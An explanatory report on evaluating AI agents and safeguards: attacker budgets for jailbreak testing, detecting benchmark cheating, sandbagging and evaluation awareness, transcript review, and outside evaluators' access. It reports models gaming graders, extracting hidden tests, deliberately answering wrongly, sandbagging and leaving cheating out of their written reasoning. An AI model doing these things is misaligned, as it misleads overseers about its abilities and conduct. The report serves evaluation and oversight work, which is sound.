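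Even a low refusal rate can affect a comparison. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) recorded only 82 refusals, mostly on safety questions, in 29,140 evaluations of ten chat models. But Claude and Gemini, which otherwise did well, accounted for 55 of them, and the researchers gave every refusal the maximum penalty. A penalty may be reasonable in a study of users' experience, although the right size is debatable, but in a study of ability it would penalise a model for its developer's safety policy.

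### Describing the attacker

Nobody can show that safeguards would stop every possible attacker, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers turn each usage policy into a requirement for the safeguards. Ideally, the requirement states which attackers it covers and any assumptions about them.

An adversary model describes who attacks, with what skill, access and budget. Two invented examples for the server test might be:

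| | Lone beginner | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Copies methods that others have published | Develops new methods and writes its own software |
| Access | One account on the public product | Many accounts, including direct access for its own software |
| Budget | Two weeks and $1,000 | Six months and $100,000 |

OpenAI says a test should match the adversary, so a claim about expert attackers requires testing an expert's attack from the first request to the finished task. OpenAI reports that expert testers at UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in agent tasks. Testing with only plain requests could have missed this jailbreak.

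Evaluators often can't match an attacker exactly, since few can spend six months on one model. NIST suggests compensating by making their job easier, for example by giving them more access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. It also recommends that evaluators know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and that they be protected from legal action for breaking the terms of service.

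The evaluator must also define a successful attack, because a method that gets the model to comply may also make its answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters designed to stop jailbreaks, counts an answer as successful if it scores at least half as much as the answer a model without safeguards gives to the same question. The study classifies an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of eight test questions. A safeguard test scored this way therefore also needs a run with the safeguards off.

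### How much the attacker should be able to spend

OpenAI warns that a weak attack can make safeguards look stronger than they are, and that too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. Suppose the skilled attacker in the server test achieves four of the 40 possible successes after spending $1,000, 18 after $10,000 and 32 after $100,000. Reporting only the last figure would exaggerate the danger from a beginner with $1,000, while stopping at $1,000 would badly understate what the criminal group could do.

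Spending too much on an evaluation is easier to correct than spending too little, because an evaluator who has recorded costs can work out the results at any smaller budget but not at a larger one.

Several groups have therefore moved away from a single success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports jailbreak success as a function of the computing power used, because a fixed limit on the number of attempts can hide large differences in effort. For agents, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how long an attacker takes to complete every stage of a harmful task. It uses survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. These methods can account for attacks that hadn't succeeded when the budget ran out, just as they account for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

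A safeguard rating based on cost still depends on how the evaluator assumes the attacker works. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) rates safeguards by the estimated cost of finding a reusable jailbreak: weak below $500, moderate up to $5,000, and strong above that. It models one attacker who screens candidate methods before testing them thoroughly, and another who tests every candidate in full.

Suppose one of 20 candidates works, a quick screen costs $5 and a full test costs $100. On average, an attacker reaches the working candidate after 10.5 tries. An attacker who fully tests each one until then spends about $1,050, so the safeguards rate as moderate. An attacker who screens candidates first and fully tests only the one that passes spends about $150 if the screen is always right, so the same safeguards rate as weak. The leaderboard bases its costs partly on the price of using the model,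 so a developer could lower its safeguards' rating just by halving its prices.

Finding a jailbreak can also cost much more than using it. If the criminal group spends $100,000 on a method and then publishes it, the lone beginner can use it for free. In that case, a large test budget doesn't overstate the danger from beginners, because the relevant budget is that of the most capable person willing to share. It could overstate the danger if every attack needed expensive new work. Evaluators should therefore report these two costs separately.

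Clymer and colleagues plan for leaks by having the testers keep working after release, using methods that appear on social media and black markets. NIST recommends a margin of safety for similar reasons, and a larger margin when risks are more severe or uncertain.

### From effort to risk

A cost or a number of hours doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to work that out for misuse by novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

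Threat experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester then tries to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time the tester has spent. The developer doesn't enforce bans, because they would interrupt the testing. Instead, it tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds to their time a separate team's estimate of how long it would take to get a new one.

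The next step compares the risk without the AI system, with an unprotected version, and with the protected version. This requires estimating how the time a novice spends affects their chance of causing harm, and how long novices would persist. In a simple case, if the answers would save a novice 50 hours but take 100 hours to get, the safeguards have removed most of the reason to use the model.

The method makes the assumptions visible, but some are hard to check. The estimates rely partly on experts' judgement, and nobody can observe how long a would-be attacker will persist. The example also covers only novices, so it can't support a claim about skilled groups.

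### Who should set the budget

A developer can make its safeguards look better by giving the attacker a small budget. OpenAI's warning about excessive budgets is correct, but it also suits a company whose safeguards are under test. A developer can fairly complain if an evaluator reports a jailbreak without mentioning that it took a team of experts several months. Outside evaluators have an interest in the result too, since a broken safeguard attracts more attention than one that held.

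NIST recommends testers who are independent of the developer and have no incentive to overlook flaws. UK AISI's principles advise developers to have third parties gather or assess the evidence. Neither recommendation specifies who decides how much the hypothetical attacker can spend.

It is best not to let one party choose a single budget for the test. Before the test, threat experts who don't work for the developer should describe the attacker and estimate the attacker's budget. The evaluator should then test beyond that budget if it can afford to, publish the results at every level of spending, and mark the experts' estimate. The developer could argue publicly that the estimate is too high, but readers would still see the other results.

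Extra testing still costs money, so the results only cover attackers up to a certain budget. In the server test, that limit is $100,000, and the attacker's successes are still rising at that point. The evaluator could report how the safeguards performed against a criminal group with that budget, but not how they would perform against a government with $10 million.

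## Checking whether a score means what it appears to mean

An agent can pass a task that it can't do, and fail one that it can. If it copies the answer from a website, it gets the same mark as an agent that broke into the practice server. If it deliberately answers wrongly, it gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to check samples for known hazards every time they run an assessment. Two of these, refusals and broken tasks, usually make a score too low. The others are harder to see in the results:

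| Hazard | Effect on the score | How evaluators look for it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Compare the agent's steps with the intended solution | A new kind of shortcut, or one that looks like ordinary work |
| Contamination | Too high | Search transcripts for looked-up answers; test whether the model already knows details of the task | A solution the model remembers but doesn't recite |
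| Sandbagging | Too low | Compare scores with and without a reason to do badly | A model that underperforms equally in both conditions |
| Evaluation awareness | Either way, or no effect | Read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test | A suspicion the model doesn't write down |

Evaluation awareness distorts a score only if it changes the model's behavior. A model that suspects it is being tested might hide an ability or behave better than it would with real customers.

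### CAISI's search for cheating

Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's study of cheating in December 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. One type is *solution contamination*, in which the agent gets information that reveals the answer. In the refund test, it might read the right amount in a leftover answer file. The other type is *grader gaming*, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. It might type "refunded" into the database field the grader checks, without paying anybody.

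CAISI had too many old transcripts for its staff to read, so it used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The model returns a confidence from 1 to 10 for each type of cheating, with its reasons and the relevant message numbers. Three models review each transcript, and CAISI reported cases where their average confidence was at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

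| Benchmark | What the agents did | Where CAISI found it | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a newer version of the code, which contained the fix | o3 twice | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini five times | 0.2% |
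| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Several models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

CAISI warns that its reviewers may have missed some cases, so the percentages are lower bounds. They are also averages and can hide large differences between models. All five cases of passing the tests without a proper fix came from o4-mini, which ran each task once, so it cheated this way in 1% of its runs. One percentage point matters little when judging what o4-mini can do, but it could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

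CVE-Bench had the most serious problem because several models found the same loopholes. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that sent a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. At least three of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model used, so an agent could gain 20 percentage points without being able to do those three tasks.

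Whether the flood of data counts as cheating depends on what the result is used to claim. It shows that the agent can take a server offline, which may be what a company wants to know, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o can exploit that vulnerability.

Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench results tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a puzzle has been solved, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests, but this didn't raise their scores because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading.

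### Cheating by newer models

The models CAISI examined date from 2024 and 2025. The best evidence on newer models is UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), which covers five models in hacking tests. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and the agent takes it as a shortcut to its goal. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. They searched for solutions online, attacked systems that weren't targets, and probed the evaluation software for answers.

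The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from UK AISI's charts. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The gap between these rates and CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench doesn't show that cheating has become more common, because UK AISI's figures include failed attempts and the tasks and rules were different. UK AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

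UK AISI used a language model to find the cheating attempts, and tested the model on transcripts in which people had already identified cheating. UK AISI says the model may still have missed some attempts. Its staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, none of those scores includes a successful cheat.

An evaluator has to check an agent's actions, such as which files it opened and which addresses it contacted, because asking the model what it did is unreliable. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 had no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

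### Answers from training data or the harness

A transcript can show an agent looking up an answer during the test. It is much less useful for detecting an answer the model learned in training, because the agent may go straight to the correct solution, as a skilled programmer would.

OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before attempting it. For example, an evaluator could give the model the title of a software bug without the code. If the model names the function that needs fixing, the problem was probably in its training data. Failing to name it is weaker evidence that the test is clean, because the model may have learned the method without being able to reproduce the details. A set of new tasks of similar difficulty provides a better check. If the model scores 80% on the public tasks and 55% on the new ones,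 contamination is a likely explanation, although the new tasks may be harder than the evaluator thinks.

The harness can also leak answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper on the Princeton project that tested CORE-Bench, describes an agent supplied with τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. Some of the worked examples in the agent's prompt came from the benchmark itself. The researchers discovered this only after testing the agent, and they removed its results.

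### How to score a run in which the agent cheated

An evaluator who finds cheating must then decide how to score the run. In its time-horizon tests, METR runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. OpenAI reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4, about six hours, would have been about 13 hours without this review.

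The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
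|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

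To see what each rule assumes, suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It passes 50 without cheating, passes 30 by cheating, and fails 20. The evaluator wants to know how often it would have succeeded if it had not cheated.

| Treatment of the 30 cheating runs | Score | What this assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50% | The agent would have failed them all |
| Discarded | 71% | It would have succeeded as often as in the other 70 |
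| Successes | 80% | It would have succeeded in them all |

One reason for **counting cheating as failure** is that the agent hasn't shown it can do the tasks it cheated on. A customer who asked for working software would not accept code that only fools the tests. The rule also removes any benefit from cheating. But it can understate ability, since an agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. That error is unsafe when the score is used to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The rule also makes a model that often cheats look less capable than an equally able model that doesn't, so comparisons between models partly measure how well they follow rules.

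**Discarding the runs** where an agent cheated works if cheating is rare and has little to do with how hard the task is. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding the affected runs when violations are rare and automatically marking them as failures when violations are common. If agents cheat more on tasks they find hard, as is likely, discarding many runs leaves an easier set than the original and raises the score. In an extreme case, discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

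An evaluator can publish all three scores, 50%, 71% and 80%, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. If the evaluator has found all the cheating, the score the agent would have earned without cheating should lie between the lowest and the highest. But a developer can't tell from a range of 11 to 270 hours what precautions to take, and someone who wants to make a point can quote whichever figure suits them.

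The best course is to choose the scoring rule before the test, count runs that used the shortcut as failures in the headline score, and publish the other versions of the score beside it with the number of runs affected. The evaluator should then close the loophole and rerun those tasks, because only new runs can show what the agent does without the shortcut. If the agent succeeds in 12 of 30 new runs, the score is 62%. Until those results are available, an argument that a model is safe because it is weak should allow for the highest of the three figures.

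### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

A model might do badly on purpose to avoid the consequences it expects from a high score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would face a penalty for doing too well in physics and wrote, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly."

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a similar reason to underperform. The model had information suggesting that high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. Apollo compared its answers with those it gave in a control condition without this incentive. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 answered 100% of the questions correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third, so it showed almost no sign of underperforming deliberately.

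Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples with the incentive, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested for alignment, which means behaving as its developers intend. Apollo found no such signs in the control condition.

The correct answers show that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in this situation. Its rate of suspicion was 52% with the incentive and 0% without it, which suggests that the incentive revealed the test. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a good reason to answer honestly, so the result doesn't show what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the threat.

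The awareness figure doesn't prove that suspicion caused the good behaviour either. The model gave correct answers in 99.6% of samples, so it must have been correct in over 99% of the 48% without clear signs of suspicion. But it may have been suspicious in those samples too, since UK AISI's results on cheating show how much can be missing from a model's written reasoning.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the earlier model GPT-5 did sandbag to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could pursue a long-term goal. GPT-5.5 may be more honest, or it may be better at recognising the test, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone.

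A fall in visible awareness is just as hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found explicit mentions of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These figures use a different measure from the 52%. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or may write down its suspicions less often. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a lot about the evaluation environment. It says that much less bad behaviour in future models could make it more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

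Some evaluators have found evaluation awareness strong enough to undermine the whole assessment. In a forum post, Ivanov says that Apollo cited this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. The European Union's code of practice requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging (Apollo Research, 2026) and safety margins for uncertainty in the assessment.

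Evaluators can make their tests less obvious. An incentive would attract less suspicion in an ordinary email that the agent comes across than in a paragraph at the top of the prompt. Small details can also reveal a test. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only after the benchmark's release. Even with a more realistic test, evaluators can't prove that a model was unaware of being tested, so they should report how often it visibly recognized the test alongside the score.

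### Reviewing transcripts step by step

Most of these checks require someone to read a record of what the agent did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure that draws on the experience of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations.

The reviewer first decides what question the transcripts should answer. The reviewer can start with "Did anything go wrong?" but has to narrow it to something a reader can recognise, such as "Did the agent open a file containing the solution?" Kirgis and colleagues add that the purpose determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases needs to catch every case and can tolerate many false alarms, while someone measuring how much a behaviour affects the score has to control both false alarms and missed cases.

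The logs also have to be complete. A reviewer who doesn't have the agent's full instructions can't tell whether downloading a program broke the rules.

**Sampling.** People then read a sample by hand, before anyone builds an automated tool. Random selection gives a fair picture but is likely to miss rare events. At CAISI's rate of 0.3%, 50 random transcripts have only a 14% chance of including a successful cheat. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest adding transcripts that look unusual:

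- successful runs with very few steps, which may contain a shortcut
- runs that hit a limit or produced tool errors
- tasks that the agent passes on some runs and fails on others
- cases where the agent solved a hard task but failed an easier one, which might be a sign of sandbagging

Reading only the start and end of some transcripts lets the reviewer cover more of them, though some need reading in full.

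**Automated scanners.** A scanner is a program that searches every transcript for a pattern. The simplest scanners look for specific words or error messages. Dubois and colleagues tried this on Cybench, where they suspected that refusals were lowering the scores. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models refused in too many other ways, so they switched to a language model that sorted each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

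A language model needs careful instructions to scan transcripts. Some scanners carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the scanner to cite the passage it relied on, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They also suggest an "other" category for behaviour the rubric doesn't cover. CAISI deliberately had its reviewers flag too much at first, such as all internet searches, and then used human review to narrow the rules. Its reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions.

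Models can overlook material in the middle of long transcripts. The reviewer can split these transcripts into shorter pieces, but inconsistent behaviour may then be harder to spot. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns a very long run into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the original messages. Scanners can also find faults in the test itself. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), they are useful for checking whether the tools kept working and whether the agent could access the answers.

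People check a scanner as they would a model grader, by labelling a set of transcripts themselves. The set has to include runs the scanner didn't flag, so that they can find cases it missed. The two measures that matter are *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real cases that the scanner finds.

The refusal scanner scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines the two, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one of the researchers supplied the labels. The researchers also used the validation results to improve the rubric, then checked the new version against the same set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on transcripts that nobody used to develop the rubric, for the same reason that a harness needs separate tasks for tuning and testing.

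Harder judgements produce more disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench for errors and ambiguities, and found 25 flawed tasks by hand. They then compared three other reviews with their own:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also on the list of 25 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |
| A manual review by researchers at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |

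The two models missed few of the flawed tasks but flagged many sound ones, so they are useful for a first filter but shouldn't make the final decision. The two human teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, so the list of 25 may also contain errors.

A scanner's precision falls when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. A person then has to read about 59 flagged transcripts to find nine cases, which is still far less work than reading all 1,000. Finding the tenth case is harder, because a random check of 100 unflagged transcripts has only about an 11% chance of including it. Testing the scanner on known examples of cheating, as UK AISI did, gives a better estimate of what it misses, but covers only the methods people have already discovered.

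Kirgis and colleagues advise counting how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs to see how much it affected the score. If almost all the cheating is in failed runs, as with the guesses on Cybench, it hasn't raised the score much. When they removed the 25 flawed airline tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Their review also found a weakness that the scores did not show and that would matter to a shop choosing a refund agent. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored roughly the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in on tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy.

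Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. They also think that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than extra runs. This is their answer to the objection that transcript review just replaces one unreliable grader with another, at considerable cost. Their answer is convincing for cheating, since extra runs don't correct a faulty test. It is less convincing for evaluation awareness, because Dubois and colleagues list the best way to detect it as an open question.

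### Closing loopholes and stating the rules

Evaluators can also make cheating harder. CAISI recommends removing solution files and code histories from the environment, keeping agents away from the files the grader uses, and adding tests the agents can't see. It now runs coding tests offline and limits internet use in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites.

The other approach is to state in the prompt what is forbidden. CAISI found that its own rules had been unclear. Its Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up answers, while its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict. The latter banned looking up further details of the vulnerability, but CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code, as a human researcher would. The new CVE-Bench prompt allows the download, forbids looking up analyses or attack code, and warns that an attack counts as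 a failure if it achieves its effect without using the named vulnerability.

Closing a loophole is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model to avoid cheating. UK AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. But evaluators can close only the loopholes they know about, and blocking a legitimate tool can make the score too low. Repairing a benchmark also changes the test slightly, so older scores may no longer be comparable.

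Clear rules take little effort to write, and they help even when models break them. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. CAISI's new prompts reduced false alarms from its transcript reviewers, since a reviewer can judge a run more reliably against a written rule. It is also much fairer to count a run as a failure if the prompt told the agent what would count as failure.

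CAISI advises evaluators to write down only the rules they intend to enforce. If nobody enforces a ban on internet searches, a model that obeys it will score lower than one that ignores it.

Benchmark developers could save evaluators some of this work by specifying the rules and the permitted tools. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't state a clear preference on internet access. CAISI had been running the benchmark with access, and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without.

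## What third-party evaluators need to see and what they should report

Anyone with an account can test a released model by sending it tasks and grading the results. But these tests often can't show whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task, declined to do it or deliberately did badly. To find that out, or to test a model before release, an outside evaluator depends on the developer, which decides how much to share and often has a say in what the evaluator publishes.

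### What an ordinary account leaves out

In its May playbook and a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI describes what it gives outside evaluators, including checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

| What evaluators need | Why | What OpenAI says it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoints | Testing takes time, and a result that arrives after the release can't affect it | Secure access before release, since GPT-4 |
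| Reasoning traces | Answers alone may not show that a model suspected a test or planned to deceive | Traces for METR and Apollo since GPT-5 |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Refusals hide what a model can do | These versions, for evaluators whose tests need them |
| Elicitation advice | The developer knows which settings and prompts suit the model | Specific guidance, and some of OpenAI's own test results |
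| Time and computing | Long tasks and repeated trials are expensive | Payment or credits for using its models, but no stated minimum time |

Early access gives evaluators time, but the developer may change the model before release. METR's team tested GPT-4 while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC said it would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before it could reliably judge the launched model's risks, according to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. For its later model o3, OpenAI gave assessors both early checkpoints and candidates for the final version, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). An evaluator with little time could run the whole test on the checkpoint and repeat part of it on the final version. If the two scores clearly differ, the checkpoint result doesn't describe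 the released model.

Short visits also limit what evaluators can establish. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

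To answer some questions, evaluators need access to the company as well as the model. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A customer account wouldn't have given access to that system. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

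Evaluators can also review a test that they don't have the resources to repeat. When outside assessors reviewed the worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with them. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can see whether the review had any effect, though they still depend on OpenAI for the results.

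### Embedded evaluators

Third-party evaluators have mostly tested models before release, through an external interface. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, argued that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It recommends that evaluators work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It suggests they start with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

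That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators.

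On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe METR's terms at Anthropic. Those terms are much closer to an employee's access than the OpenAI terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

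| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with company computers and office space | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A set topic for each assessor, such as whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| Conversations with staff | Employees can share information much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Apollo can talk to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
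| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | No access to Slack, the internal messaging system; OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

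OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

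METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

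METR's access isn't typical of Anthropic's evaluators either. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. It gets less information than evaluators in the middle tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

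It is too early to judge either programme by its findings. If Apollo's four months began with OpenAI's announcement, they will end in March 2027.

### Two lists for two kinds of reader

OpenAI's playbook lists the information a report should give decision makers. The Network lists what evaluators should record so that others can interpret and reproduce the results. Its list includes the *commit hash*, a code that identifies the exact version of a program.

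| | OpenAI: what to report | The Network: what to record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates the limit of a capability or tests safeguards | Whether each run was for debugging, development or the final test |
| Content | Enough about the tasks to show which skills, behaviours or failures they test | The evaluation's version number and the commit hash of its code |
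| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Model version, provider, prompt templates and model settings |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, with the expected cost per success where it applies | All relevant settings, which would include the budget |
| Elicitation | The harness choices, and how closely the test matches the broader claim | Every setting tried, including those the evaluator rejected |
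| Validity checks | How evaluators looked for cheating, refusals and other problems, and how confirmed cases affected the score | Full logs of the model's work and of any model grader's decisions |

An evaluator needs both lists. If the evaluator has deleted the transcripts, nobody can check a report that reviewers found no cheating. And a buyer can't tell from complete logs alone whether the test was meant to compare two models.

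Neither list covers what access the evaluator had, who paid for the work, or whether the developer reviewed the report. In October METR proposed that evaluators disclose limits on their access and any redactions, and every report on a developer's model should include these. The Network also defines *preregistration*, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments and a draft of how they will report the results before they start work with the model. Preregistering the scoring rule prevents an evaluator from choosing the rule that gives the most striking number.

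### A model report on software repair

Suppose an evaluator has tested the invented "Model C" on fixing bugs. A short report could contain these lines:

| Line | Entry | What readers would get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Model C can fix about half of these bugs within the budget. We did not compare it with other models. | They might treat the score as a ranking. |
| Content | 120 private tasks, each a bug from a different Python project. Hidden tests check the fix. | They might conclude that the model can repair software in any language, or design it. |
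| Tested system | Checkpoint of 3 October, from the developer's own service, at high reasoning effort. The agent had a command line and a file editor but no internet. Normal safeguards were on. The developer has since trained the model further. | They would assume that the score describes the released model. |
| Budget | 5 million tokens or three hours per trial. The average cost was $4, and 84 trials hit a limit. | They might take 53% as the most the model can do. If those 84 trials had all succeeded with more time or tokens, the score would be 67%. |
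| Elicitation | We tried eight harness settings on 30 other tasks and used the best one. The developer's own harness scored 47% on the test tasks. | They couldn't rule out that 53% was the luckiest of eight attempts at the test itself. |
| Result | 318 successes in 600 trials (53%), with five trials per task. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for the choice of tasks, is 46% to 60%. | They might see a later model's 57% as clear progress. |
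| Cheating and refusals | In 18 trials, the agent copied the fix from a newer version of the software on the machine. We counted these as failures; as successes, they would raise the score to 56%. Six refusals also count as failures. | They couldn't tell whether the successes were real repairs. |
| Task checks | The original fixes passed all 120 tests, and an agent that did nothing passed none. Engineers wrote second fixes for 30 randomly chosen tasks, and all passed. | They might blame the model for failures that broken tasks had caused. |
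| Records | Evaluation version 1.2.0, with its commit hash. We have kept the prompts, settings and logs of all 600 trials. | They would have to trust our decision about the 18 trials. |
| Access and terms | We had three weeks, reasoning traces and free use of the model. The developer reviewed the draft and removed one sentence about training, which does not affect our conclusions. | They wouldn't know that the developer had a chance to change the report. |

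Even a full report leaves some uncertainty. If ten of the 120 tasks were broken, a random check of 30 would miss all ten about 5% of the time. Readers can calculate this only because the report states how many tasks the engineers checked.

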